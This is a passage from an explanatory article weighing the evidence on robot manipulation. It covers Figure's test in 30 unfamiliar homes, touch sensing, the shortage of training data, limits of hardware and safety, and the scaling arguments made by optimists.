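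Robots are also limited in where they can go and how long they can run. Delivery robots work only in small zones of certain cities, and some get stuck in the road. Most robots that carry things or people through buildings operate in places already mapped. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Wheeled robots can last 10 to 20 hours but struggle with slopes and rough ground.

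Most physical jobs involve handling objects at some point, such as when unloading Lee's self-driving truck, so progress in navigation is weak evidence that robots will soon be able to do the rest of the job.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, published the largest test so far of household skills in unfamiliar places. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robot, running a new model called Helix 2.5. Figure's chief executive called the ability to work in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics" (Adcock, 2026).

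Humanoids make the problem harder because the model has to control the whole body. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's previous model, which takes in images from the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of the body. It sends commands to every joint, including the legs and individual fingers. To make a bed, the robot has to walk to the other side, find room to stand and bend to reach a corner of the duvet.

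Figure defined success strictly, as Park (2026) explains in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of the company's report. The robot had to complete the whole task, with no partial credit. If a person stepped in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. There were 140 trials of each task:

- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy. It succeeded 56 times (40%).
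- To fold towels, it had to fold four and put them all in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel. It succeeded 87 times (62%).
- To make a bed, it had to place two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet at the head of the bed and spread the duvet out, with a limit of one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. It succeeded 94 times (67%).

Overall, it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that was not first trained on Figure's recordings of human activity succeeded 8% of the time.

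Figure called the result "zero-shot", meaning without prior examples, but only the homes and objects were new to the model. The company had trained Helix 2.5 on all three tasks elsewhere and used a separately adapted version for each. It had collected no data in the 30 homes. Staff brought toys, towels and bedding, and checked with an AI model and then by eye that these items were absent from the task training. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

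The low score for toys partly reflects the length of the task. If the robot had the same independent chance of failing on each toy, clearing all 14 toys in 40% of trials would mean it succeeded with about 94% of individual toys. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. On that assumption, the robot was somewhat better at handling a single toy than a single towel, even though it completed far fewer of the toy trials.

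The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes on four towels in Figure's film, according to Zhidongxi (智东西) in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). In the living room, the robot failed to grasp the last item, then picked it up from another angle. Adcock posted four hours of footage, far more than companies normally release. But the footage probably covers only part of the test, because the successful towel trials alone would fill over seven hours at five minutes per trial.

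GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), quotes Tony Zhao, the head of the rival company Sunday Robotics, who pointed to Figure's 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday's model, ACT-2, had folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The tests are not directly comparable, because each of Sunday's trials involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. But this explains little of the gap, since a robot with a 99.1% success rate per garment and independent errors would still fold four in a row 96% of the time. Another difference is that Figure's robot had to manage its balance and its surroundings in homes it had never entered.

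Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon, went further and called the 44% failure rate evidence that learning by imitation cannot generalise at all. That standard is too strict, because the robot had some success in all 30 homes and would have had none if nothing it learned had transferred. Zhao's criticism is more convincing, because a household would not want to supervise a machine that fails nearly half the time, especially around children or fragile objects.

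The homes may also have been easier than typical ones. GeekPark's reporter thought they looked like 30 well-lit show flats. Figure tested only three tasks, so the results don't show how the robot would do on others. Even so, this was a larger and harder test of how robots handle new surroundings than Physical Intelligence's 2025 test in three homes, where wheeled robots got credit for completing part of a task.

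### Newer models and shared tests

Some newer models can also vary how they do a task. GeekPark's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (August 2026) described a demonstration of GEN-1.5, a model from Generalist. Researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot turned the banana sideways against the table and swept the blocks in. A robot that had only memorised how to move a brush would probably have failed. But we can't infer much from one success about how often the robot would find a good solution.

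General-purpose AI models are beginning to control robots. In February, Rivière and Denain expected models built for conversation and reasoning to help mainly with planning, such as deciding where an object belongs or tracking progress through a chore. By November, OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups as its general models started running robots (Shao 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). GeekPark reports that roboticists were struck more by how OpenAI's GPT-6 handled tasks it had not trained for than by its speed or steadiness. It worked out the goal from context, tried something, checked the result and corrected itself. Models such as Helix tend to be faster at familiar tasks but may repeat a failed movement when conditions change.

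If that approach becomes fast and reliable enough, progress in general AI could directly improve robots. That would weaken the case for treating the two as separate technologies with separate timetables.

These systems are hard to rank because nearly every success rate comes from the company that built the robot, using its own tasks and rules. Public benchmarks make comparison easier, and scores on them can be low. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* lists MolmoSpaces scores of 20.5% for π0.5 and 30.8% for a version that the company Multiverse Computing had shrunk by 60%. Those scores also come from a company with a product to promote, so they aren't independent even though the benchmark is public. Still, they suggest that a model can do well in homes its developer chose and poorly on someone else's tasks.

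### Robots that do paid work

A company may put a robot in a factory because its work is worth more than it costs, because engineers want to learn from it, or because the company wants promotional footage. Only the first is direct evidence that robots can replace labour at a competitive cost.

The clearest productive uses involve specialised machines. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an industrial robot that costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, unloads heavy boxes from containers for companies such as Gap, apparently faster than people do, though an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Amazon has more than a million robotic units, but most have limited autonomy. Rivière and Denain note that purpose-built systems already work well for the tasks that robots do commercially, while the companies attempting the hardest tasks all use foundation models. Specialised robots thus do most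 of the paid work, and the most general ones are mostly still in development.

Humanoids have done some factory work. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure's previous robot, Figure 02, handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's plant in Spartanburg and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles. That is about three components per vehicle, so the robots did a very small part of the work on each car. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the cables attached to the connectors bend and sag, but it is still only one operation on one kind of product.

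Other projects are closer to paid experiments. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but people took over remotely in many unusual situations. One of its robots took about ten times as long as a person to take out the trash. The security company Asylon has an 18-month contract to test Agility's Digit humanoid for aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base (AIAIAI.FYI). Physical Intelligence supplies models to partners in several industries, but it had no revenue in late October 2026, when it was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

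Races and stunts show how well robots control their bodies, but not whether they can do a useful day's work. When Figure retired most of its Figure 02 robots, for example, it trained them on the movements of stunt performers and filmed them jumping into a furnace of molten steel.

Robots that do productive work can make up for low speed with long hours. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but argue that a robot can work 20 hours a day. With those hours, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person would match the person's output from an eight-hour shift. DYNA's napkin folder, which works at 60% of human speed, would do 12 hours' worth of human work in a 20-hour day. Figure's package-sorting humanoid, which was about four times slower than a worker in an hour-long demonstration, would do five hours' worth, and a robot ten times slower would do two.

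These figures leave out the time people spend correcting mistakes, which can easily cancel the gain. If a robot does five hours' worth of work in a day but needs a supervisor for six, the employer would be better off giving the supervisor the job. But at home, someone who is out all afternoon may not care whether the laundry takes 20 minutes or three hours, as long as it gets done and nothing breaks.

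The table below gives the best documented result for each of a range of tasks, and the evidence that robots can also do the task with new objects or in new places.

| Task | Best result | Transfer shown? | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied warehouse items | Over 99% reliable in commercial use | Yes, across thousands of types of item, but in prepared warehouses | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
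| Folding towels for businesses | Over 200,000 in three months, with 99% accepted | Limited: the items were simple and uniform | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
| Folding clothes | 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) by Sunday's ACT-2 | Yes, by a different model: π0.6 folded 50 new items in a new home | GeekPark, September 2026; Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
| Making a bed | 94 of 140 trials (67%) | Yes, to new homes and bedding | Park, September 2026 |
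| Folding four towels at home | 87 of 140 trials (62%) | Yes, to new homes and towels | Park, September 2026 |
| Putting away 13 to 15 toys | 56 of 140 trials (40%) | Yes, to new homes and toys | Park, September 2026 |
| Using an unfamiliar air fryer | Loaded a sweet potato after spoken coaching | Yes, to a new appliance | Ai and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Over 95% accurate for an hour, about four times slower than a person | No | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
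| Cleaning a kitchen | Different robots loaded dishwashers, washed a pan and wiped surfaces; none did the whole job | Partly: some of the wiping and tidying took place in new homes | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
| Cooking simple meals | Individual steps and a few simple dishes | No | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
| Assembling furniture | Positioned planks while a person drove in the screws | No | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |
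| Delivering food | Paid deliveries in several cities | Limited to small zones | Rivière and Denain, February 2026 |

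## Why is human-level manual skill hard to build?

Most tasks that robots still can't do require skilled hands. Roboticists who expect this to last point out that robots can barely feel what they touch, have little data to learn from, and have weaker and less durable bodies than people. Some of these limitations could prevent a robot from doing a task at all, while others only make it slower or more expensive than a person.

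### The argument from touch

In 2025, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. Tesla's workers folded T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras. The companies hoped that neural networks would learn dexterity from enough of this video, much as other networks had learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write. Brooks argues in his September essay on dexterity that this approach will fail.

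Brooks points out that engineers gave each of the earlier networks a front end, a first stage that converted the raw signal into a form the network could learn from.

- For speech, software cuts the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and splits each frame into bands of frequencies. This builds on the work of telephone engineers, who had found out which parts of a voice a listener needs in order to understand it.
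- For pictures, software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, and the network's early layers look for the same patterns everywhere in it. The design imitates cells that biologists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- For language, software divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. GPT-3 used 12,288 numbers per token.

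Engineers could build these front ends because people already had ways to store and send speech, pictures and writing. Nobody can record what a fingertip feels and play it back on another person's finger, so nobody knows which parts of the signal a learning system needs. Brooks also argues that human dexterity depends on touch. If so, a robot can't become dexterous from video alone, however much of it there is, because video doesn't capture what the hands feel.

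The human hand gathers a lot of information. It has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of them detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Other nerve endings, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. With numb fingertips, she took about four times as long. She fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and struggled to turn the match the right way round.

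This shows that touch makes a practised person much faster, but not that a machine needs it. The woman still lit the match, and she had spent her whole life learning to use sensitive fingertips, with no time to adapt to numb ones. One of Brooks's readers objected that an algorithm that has never had touch might learn to do the task another way. But the woman could still feel with the rest of her hand, while a robot with only cameras has no sense of touch at all.

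Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger works as a law clerk and that factory work needs a very different level of dexterity. Factory workers often reach into a space they can't see, recognise the objects there and pull out the right one.

The claim about front ends is less certain. Since about 2020, many image-recognition networks have left out most of the structure borrowed from the visual cortex, and with enough data they work at least as well. As Brooks notes, language models also became fluent without the physical experience that experts had expected them to need, so experts could be wrong about touch too.

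### Can cameras replace touch?

Surgeons have done delicate work without a sense of touch for years. They have sewn up wounds and removed appendixes with remote-controlled robots that, until the latest models, had no touch sensors. In The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025), Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley who co-founded the package-sorting company Ambi Robotics, explains that surgeons infer what is happening by watching how the tissue bends. The robots have simple grippers, so even very fine work does not always require a mechanical hand.

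However, a surgeon's brain interprets the pictures, and Goldberg expects it to be extremely difficult to make software do the same. Still, Physical Intelligence's robots have used a key and washed a greasy pan without force sensors. They can also fold cardboard boxes with simple grippers, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* is hard even by hand.

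In those tasks the cameras can see most of what matters. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) also tested tasks where they can't. The researchers, at the Toyota Research Institute, fitted a robot's two-fingered gripper with cheap pressure-sensing pads and trained versions of the same model with and without the pads, and with and without a wrist camera. All versions kept the cameras further from the hand. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 60 trials.

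| Task | Distant cameras only | Plus wrist camera | Plus touch | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the wrist camera in all three tasks, although for the plug the difference could be due to chance. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to place a rigid block in a box. The experiment used one robot, one type of pad and one training run for each version, so the exact percentages may not apply to other robots.

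These results support Brooks's view that touch provides information cameras miss, especially inside a bag. But they suggest that a front end for touch may not be so hard to build. Yang and colleagues turned the readings from each pad into a small grey picture and fed it to a network that other researchers had trained on photographs. About 200 successful demonstrations per task were enough to make the touch readings useful. Still, these tasks were much easier than lighting a match. The robot only had to erase half of the marked area to pass the wiping task, and even the best version failed more than a quarter of the time.

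Other researchers are recording touch and adding it to robot foundation models. *TacVLA* (2026) did this with a compact grid of sensors. *τ* (2026) introduced TacAura, a data set that matches camera images with touch readings and joint positions in four tasks. Its model did better than earlier ones and worked with unfamiliar objects and scenes. Figure's Helix 02 also uses touch. Fewer developers now depend on ordinary video alone, which may never produce fully dexterous robots, as Brooks predicts.

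### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots lack the ready-made data that the web supplies to language models. They need camera images matched with the commands that moved a robot's motors. People usually have to record this data through teleoperation, which means controlling a robot remotely. As Goldberg explains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), eight hours of this work produces only eight hours of data.

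Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an editorial in Science Robotics, estimated the size of the shortage by converting a language model's training data into reading time. At an average speed of 238 words a minute, with no breaks for sleep, a person would take

W / (238 × 60 × 24 × 365.25) years

to read W words. That is about 125 million words a year, so 100,000 years of reading comes to about 12.5 trillion words. This is about the right size for a modern model. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that Meta trained a version of its Llama model on 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a person would need about 90,000 years to read them.

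The largest robot data set that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings. Goldberg concluded that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years, but later told The Investor's Podcast that this was "exaggerating to make a point". The figure makes more sense as a ratio of 100,000 to 1, because a thousand robots can collect a year of data in less than nine hours. Goldberg used that ratio in a talk at MIT, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (2025).

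Data sets have grown since then. According to a blog post by David Roth, Xiaomi trained a model on 100,000 hours of movements recorded without a robot, then on more than 7,200 hours from real robots in homes. The first set alone is about 11 years of data, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 9,000 to 1 if it were as useful as data from real robots.

Two other sources, video and simulation, look large enough to fill the gap, but it is hard to get precise enough data from either. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to work out exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. A simulator can generate as much practice as anyone wants to pay for, but it is hard to simulate accurately the friction and tiny changes of shape involved in handling objects. Goldberg notes in an editorial that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries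 a glass of water or drops it. Developers are working on both problems, and some also collect data from robots that already do paid work.

### Can we compare hours with words?

Goldberg's ratio depends on treating an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot work, and there is no strong reason to treat them that way. *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026), a blog post, notes that ten seconds of grasping, filmed at 30 frames a second, produces 300 detailed images. A person would read about 40 words in that time.

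The gap can disappear if we count the raw quantity of data instead. In Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimates that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. By his estimate, all the text used to train one of those models equals about a month of what a child sees. A robot whose cameras took in as much as a child's eyes would record over ten times that much data in a year.

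But most of that data is repetitive. Two successive frames of a hand closing on a cup are almost identical, whereas the next sentence in a book usually adds new information. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* assumes a robot records ten frames a second, each containing only one useful token. At that rate, one robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous work to collect the 2 trillion tokens needed to match the training data of Llama 2, an older Meta model. After allowing for time when the robot is idle or learns nothing new, the post estimates 70,000 robot-years.

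If each frame contained 100 useful tokens, the estimate would fall to 700 robot-years, and a thousand robots could do the work in about eight months. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much a robot learns from each frame, which nobody knows.

It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical skill is more complex. But Peike Li cites an analysis of 327 papers, which found that robot models often improve faster with extra data than language models do. Children learn to use their hands in a few years, though evolution has given them a head start.

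These objections weaken the 100,000-year figure but not the claim that robots lack useful data. The data most lacks variety. A factory robot that makes the same weld a million times adds thousands of hours to the total, but a model would learn almost nothing from them about opening a jar.

### Hands, motors and batteries

Some jobs would be physically difficult for current robots even with perfect software. *What Humanoid Robots Can't Grasp*, an essay by a former Tesla employee, describes how people install wiring in a car. A worker ducks through the door frame, twists sideways, looks up and guides the wires through a hole, often in under 30 seconds and without scratching the paint. The work requires strong, sensitive hands and a flexible body that can repeat the movement all day.

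A hardware limit prevents a task if no arrangement of existing machines could do it. If a different gripper, a spare battery or a slower pace would solve the problem, the limit only makes the task slower or more expensive. One way to test whether hardware is preventing a task is to have a skilled person control the robot. Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under remote control, which suggests that their bodies were good enough for bartending but their software wasn't. We learn less from a failed attempt, because the problem may be that the operator can't feel what the robot is touching.

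A robot hand may be too weak for a task. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms, and the five-fingered Shadow hand only 4, so neither could lift a full ten-litre bucket of water. A large industrial gripper could lift the bucket easily but couldn't thread a wire through a hole. Employers can get round this by using two robots or changing the tool, unless the job needs strength and delicacy at the same time.

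Robot hands are weak partly because of their motors. An electric motor produces little turning force for its weight. Smaller motors produce even less, and very small ones mostly produce heat. Engineers usually add a gearbox to turn fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation, but the gearbox adds weight and can wear out. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding possible replacements, including magnetic gears, clutches that let several joints share one gearbox, and artificial muscles. One of these muscles contracts when a current runs through it, but it still needs a very high voltage.

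Goldberg says that Chinese companies are producing about a hundred robot hand designs, and that the best can move as freely as human hands. The main difficulty is controlling them, but they also have to last. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work, whereas one German company sells over a thousand kinds of simple two-jaw gripper.

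Touch sensors raise a similar problem. Inference Magazine mentions robot hands with 17 and 94 touch sensors, compared with 17,000 receptors in a human hand. The Toyota pads have 1,024 sensing points in total, though they detect fewer kinds of sensation. Pads also wear out, and Yang and colleagues found that a replacement can give different readings from the original, which could cause errors in a model trained on the original pad.

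Heat and battery life mainly affect cost. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool. It can therefore work between a third and three-fifths of the time, so an employer might need two or three robots to keep one job going. The G1's battery lasts less than two hours, but Scientific American reports that another humanoid, UBTECH's Walker S2, can change its own battery. Short battery life could stop work far from any power supply, but in a factory it mostly means buying more batteries.

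Wear also costs money. An industrial robot may repeat one movement over a thousand times a day, so manufacturers design it for quick repairs. A humanoid has many more joints to maintain. Humanoids are also expensive to buy. The Stanford review gives average prices of up to $200,000 in 2024, although a basic G1 costs $13,500.

### Walking near people

Safety is a more serious obstacle for humanoids with legs. People walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step and release it in the next. Most humanoids have stiff bodies and stay upright by correcting every wobble with powerful motors. According to Brooks, a robot that falls during one of these corrections can swing its metal legs hard enough to injure anyone nearby.

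Small humanoids can seem harmless, but the danger grows quickly with size. If engineers double a robot's height, width and depth, its mass increases by a factor of

2³ = 8

and the same movements take about eight times as much energy. A robot that topples over also falls from twice the height, so the energy of the fall is about 16 times as great. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

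Many machines become safe when someone cuts the power, but a legged humanoid may collapse. In warehouses, this mostly adds cost. Agility keeps its humanoids inside safety enclosures, and other companies replace the legs with wheels, which stay stable without power. Care work is harder because a robot that helps someone out of bed has to touch them and support their weight. 1X made its home robot light and flexible to reduce the risk, but still excluded families with young children from its planned home trials.

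### The case that humanoids won't catch up soon

Understanding AI argues that these problems will take many years, possibly decades, to solve. It expects companies to eventually make legged robots safe and useful. Its main concern is how much work remains after a robot learns to perform a task in a demonstration.

Training a robot for a single task takes a lot of effort, and conventional machines already do most of the jobs that would justify it. That leaves new robots with work that varies too much for conventional machines but not too much for current AI. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute, though Galbot says newer versions are twice as fast. Galbot also had to train the robot for five minutes whenever the warehouse added a product.

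Longer jobs also require memory. Someone who rebuilds an engine has to remember for hours which parts they have removed. A robot's sensors produce up to a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to process at once. Physical Intelligence's model summarises what it has seen in words, which lets it remember up to 15 minutes. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI models to handle the long-term planning. The newsletter Understanding AI doubts that planning separates so neatly from physical work, because people often discover something halfway through a job that changes the plan.

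Like Holson, the article compares robots with self-driving cars. In 2015, the head of Google's self-driving car project said the team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. Waymo, which grew out of the project, now operates in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. Robots are expensive to deploy too. A robot's purchase price has historically been well under half of what a customer pays to get it working.

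The concern about new tasks may become outdated first. Understanding AI itself reports that Generalist and Skild AI had announced models that could learn a task from a single demonstration, and Figure published its test in 30 unfamiliar homes in September. The concern about deployment is harder to dismiss, because some faults only appear after long use. Several of Agility's humanoids began to fall over when they crouched because of a hardware fault that better training would not have prevented. After thousands of steps, a circuit board in the leg had bent enough for a cable to come loose when the robot crouched and slip back into place when it stood up.

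## Why do optimists expect rapid progress in robotics?

Most optimists agree that robots are unreliable and that data for training them is scarce. They expect both problems to shrink quickly because researchers overcame similar ones in language models by training general models on broad data and then scaling up both. Much of the evidence that this works for robots comes from companies that sell robot models, but a car maker's laboratory ran one of the most careful experiments.

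### Does learning many tasks help with one?

During the last decade, language researchers found that pretraining one model on broad text and fine-tuning it for each task worked better than training a new model for each task. Rivière and Denain see early signs that the same is becoming true in robotics.

The Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Its researchers pretrained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public recordings and their own recordings of more than 500 tasks. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with specialists, models of the same design trained only on that task. The models controlled a pair of robot arms at a table in 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, staff tested the models in random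 order without knowing which was which, and matched each object's starting position to a reference picture.

Among tasks included in pretraining, the fine-tuned general model did at least as well as the specialist on all three real tasks and 15 of 16 simulated ones. Under familiar conditions, it was clearly better on only three of the simulated tasks. When the researchers changed things like the lighting, colours and camera positions, that number rose to ten. Pretraining therefore helped most when conditions changed, as they constantly do outside a laboratory.

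Five other real tasks were longer and new to the general model. In one, the robot had to core an apple, unsheathe a knife, slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it away. The fine-tuned model got clearly further than the specialist in four of the five tasks, but finished clearly more often in only two. The specialist never managed to set a breakfast table, and a pretrained model got further at this task with 15% of the specialist's training data. The researchers estimated that pretraining reduced the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five, and a general-purpose robot would depend on savings like this.

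However, the general model still needed fine-tuning. Without it, the model never clearly beat the specialists in the real trials and was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons. Even after fine-tuning, the robot failed to leave its starting position in 89 of 200 trials of a simulated task that involved turning a cup upside down. The researchers also didn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the same model again, so luck may explain some of the differences. They warned that many robotics papers use too few trials to distinguish a real improvement from noise.

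### Does more data reliably make better robots?

The Toyota researchers also varied the amount of pretraining. They used a quarter of their own tasks, then half, then all of them, and finally added the public recordings. When they fine-tuned with 15% of the available task data, every increase in pretraining helped the simulated robot get further, and the improvement was smooth.

The company Generalist has tried the same thing on a much larger scale. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes a model pretrained on 270,000 hours of manual work. The company measured how far the model's predicted movements were from the recorded ones. After fine-tuning, this error followed a power law:

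L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results for each set of tasks. Every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion, so progress can be predictable, but collecting enough data can still be very expensive. If α were 0.1, for example, each doubling would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

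More data helped only if the model was large enough. A version with one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) soon stopped improving, while versions with six and seven billion kept getting better.

Lower prediction error does not necessarily mean a robot will complete more tasks. A movement can differ from the recording and still work, while a tiny error at the wrong moment can ruin the attempt. Generalist therefore also ran blind tests on real robots. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often, even when the company fine-tuned them on only 5.6 hours of task recordings. The best models reached 99% success on some tasks, but used more than 550 hours of task recordings. Generalist gave a formula for prediction error but not for success, so we can't calculate how much data would make a robot reliable enough for a particular job.

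In April 2026, Generalist announced a successor, GEN-1, pretrained on more than half a million hours. The company published detailed comparisons for three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot recordings for each task. It also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0. These are large gains in five months, but we can't tell how much came from additional data, because Generalist also changed its training methods, let the robots learn from experience and altered how the model runs. The company chose the tasks, and it acknowledged that some others it tried did not reach 99%.

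Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, is one of the best-known optimists, but he doubts that robotics scales predictably yet. In a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, he compared the field to language modelling before companies began scaling up established designs. Researchers are still working out which designs and data mixtures to scale. If he is right, a scaling curve measured in 2026 may be of little use for predicting progress by 2030, because a better method could replace the one it describes.

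Robots could also improve through advances in general-purpose AI. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that robotics companies mostly scale their own models on their own data, so they gain little from each new general-purpose model. But a sufficiently capable general-purpose model might control robots itself or greatly improve how they learn. The essay's Substack version concludes that the scaling laws for robots might therefore underestimate how quickly robots could improve.

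### How much computing power is to spare?

In August 2025, the largest models for robotic manipulation were trained with only about 1% as much computation as the largest AI models in other fields, according to Epoch AI. It estimated the training computation of 26 models that had handled real objects, fitted a trend line to 14 that were among the largest of their time, and compared that line with a similar one for frontier AI. The robotics line had reached about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.5 in 2022.

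A robotics company that found a good use for 100 times more computation would not have to wait for the chip industry to grow, because developers of other models already use that much. The increase could also be fast. OpenAI took a little over two years to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, which used about 80 times as much computation.

But the gap does not show that more spending alone would improve robots. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also build other, much larger models, so these laboratories could have used more computation if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI suspects that hardware limits and a shortage of robot data held them back. If either constraint eases, the unused computing power could suddenly speed up progress.

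Robots also have to react quickly, which makes large models harder to use. When Patel interviewed Levine in September 2025, he estimated that Physical Intelligence's model had a couple of billion parameters, took a tenth of a second to respond and remembered only about the last second. A larger model or a longer memory would need more computation for every response, which could make a robot too slow to keep from dropping a plate.

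The 1% figure is also rough. It includes the computation used to train any language or image model the robot model was built on. The largest known training run on robot tasks alone used about 10²³ calculations, which is 4% of the total on the trend line. But Epoch AI left out some important models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their computation well enough.

The estimate also excludes computation used to create training data, which can be large. The chip company NVIDIA trained its robot model GR00T-N1 partly on data from its Cosmos models, which generate artificial video. The largest Cosmos model took about 20 times as much computation to train as GR00T-N1. If artificial data proves good enough, companies could use spare computing power to generate some of the data they lack.

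### Where could more data come from?

Teleoperation produces the most directly useful recordings, and Toyota's researchers collected most of their own data this way. Patel asked Levine why Physical Intelligence didn't hire 100 times as many operators. Levine replied that this could teach robots more tasks, but that the company didn't yet know which data would make them faster, more reliable and better at handling surprises. He estimated that the company's data set was a tenth to a hundredth the size of those used to train models on images and text together.

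People can also record their own work without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the "data hands" that Generalist gives them, which are wearable pincers that capture small movements and what the wearer sees. All of GEN-1's pretraining data came from people wearing such devices. Half a million hours of recordings is about 57 years, which would reduce Goldberg's data gap from 100,000:1 to about 1,750:1 if the recordings were as useful as data from robots. GEN-1's results are good evidence that much of the skill carries over to robots, although the pincers record hand movements that a model would have to guess from ordinary video.

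Levine thinks robots should learn from their own experience first and from people afterwards. He told The Peterman Post about an experiment in which his colleagues added video of people to a model already trained on robots, then examined how it represented each task internally. When the model had little robot experience, it represented human and robot actions separately, even for the same task. When it had a lot of experience from many kinds of robot, it grouped the actions by task. This suggests that video of people becomes more useful as a model gains physical experience. But GEN-1 shows that a company can also start with people, at least if it records their movements precisely.

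Simulation is the cheapest way to give robots a huge amount of practice. Skild AI pretrains its model in simulation with many different robot bodies, and its robot put real wireless earphones into their case, which shows that skills built on simulated practice can work on a delicate real object. But even a carefully built simulator can give misleading results. Toyota's robots did better in reality than in simulation at placing a kiwi fruit and at turning a mug the right way up. The simulator's time limit may explain the difference for the mug, but the researchers hadn't found the reason for the kiwi.

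Robots that already do useful work could become the largest source of data. Optimists hope for a feedback loop, which Levine calls a flywheel:

1. A company gives robots a job they can already do fairly well, with people available to help.
2. The robots record their work, including their mistakes and how they or their helpers corrected them.
3. The company uses these recordings to improve the model.
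4. The robots can then do more jobs with less help, so more customers want them and the fleet produces more data.

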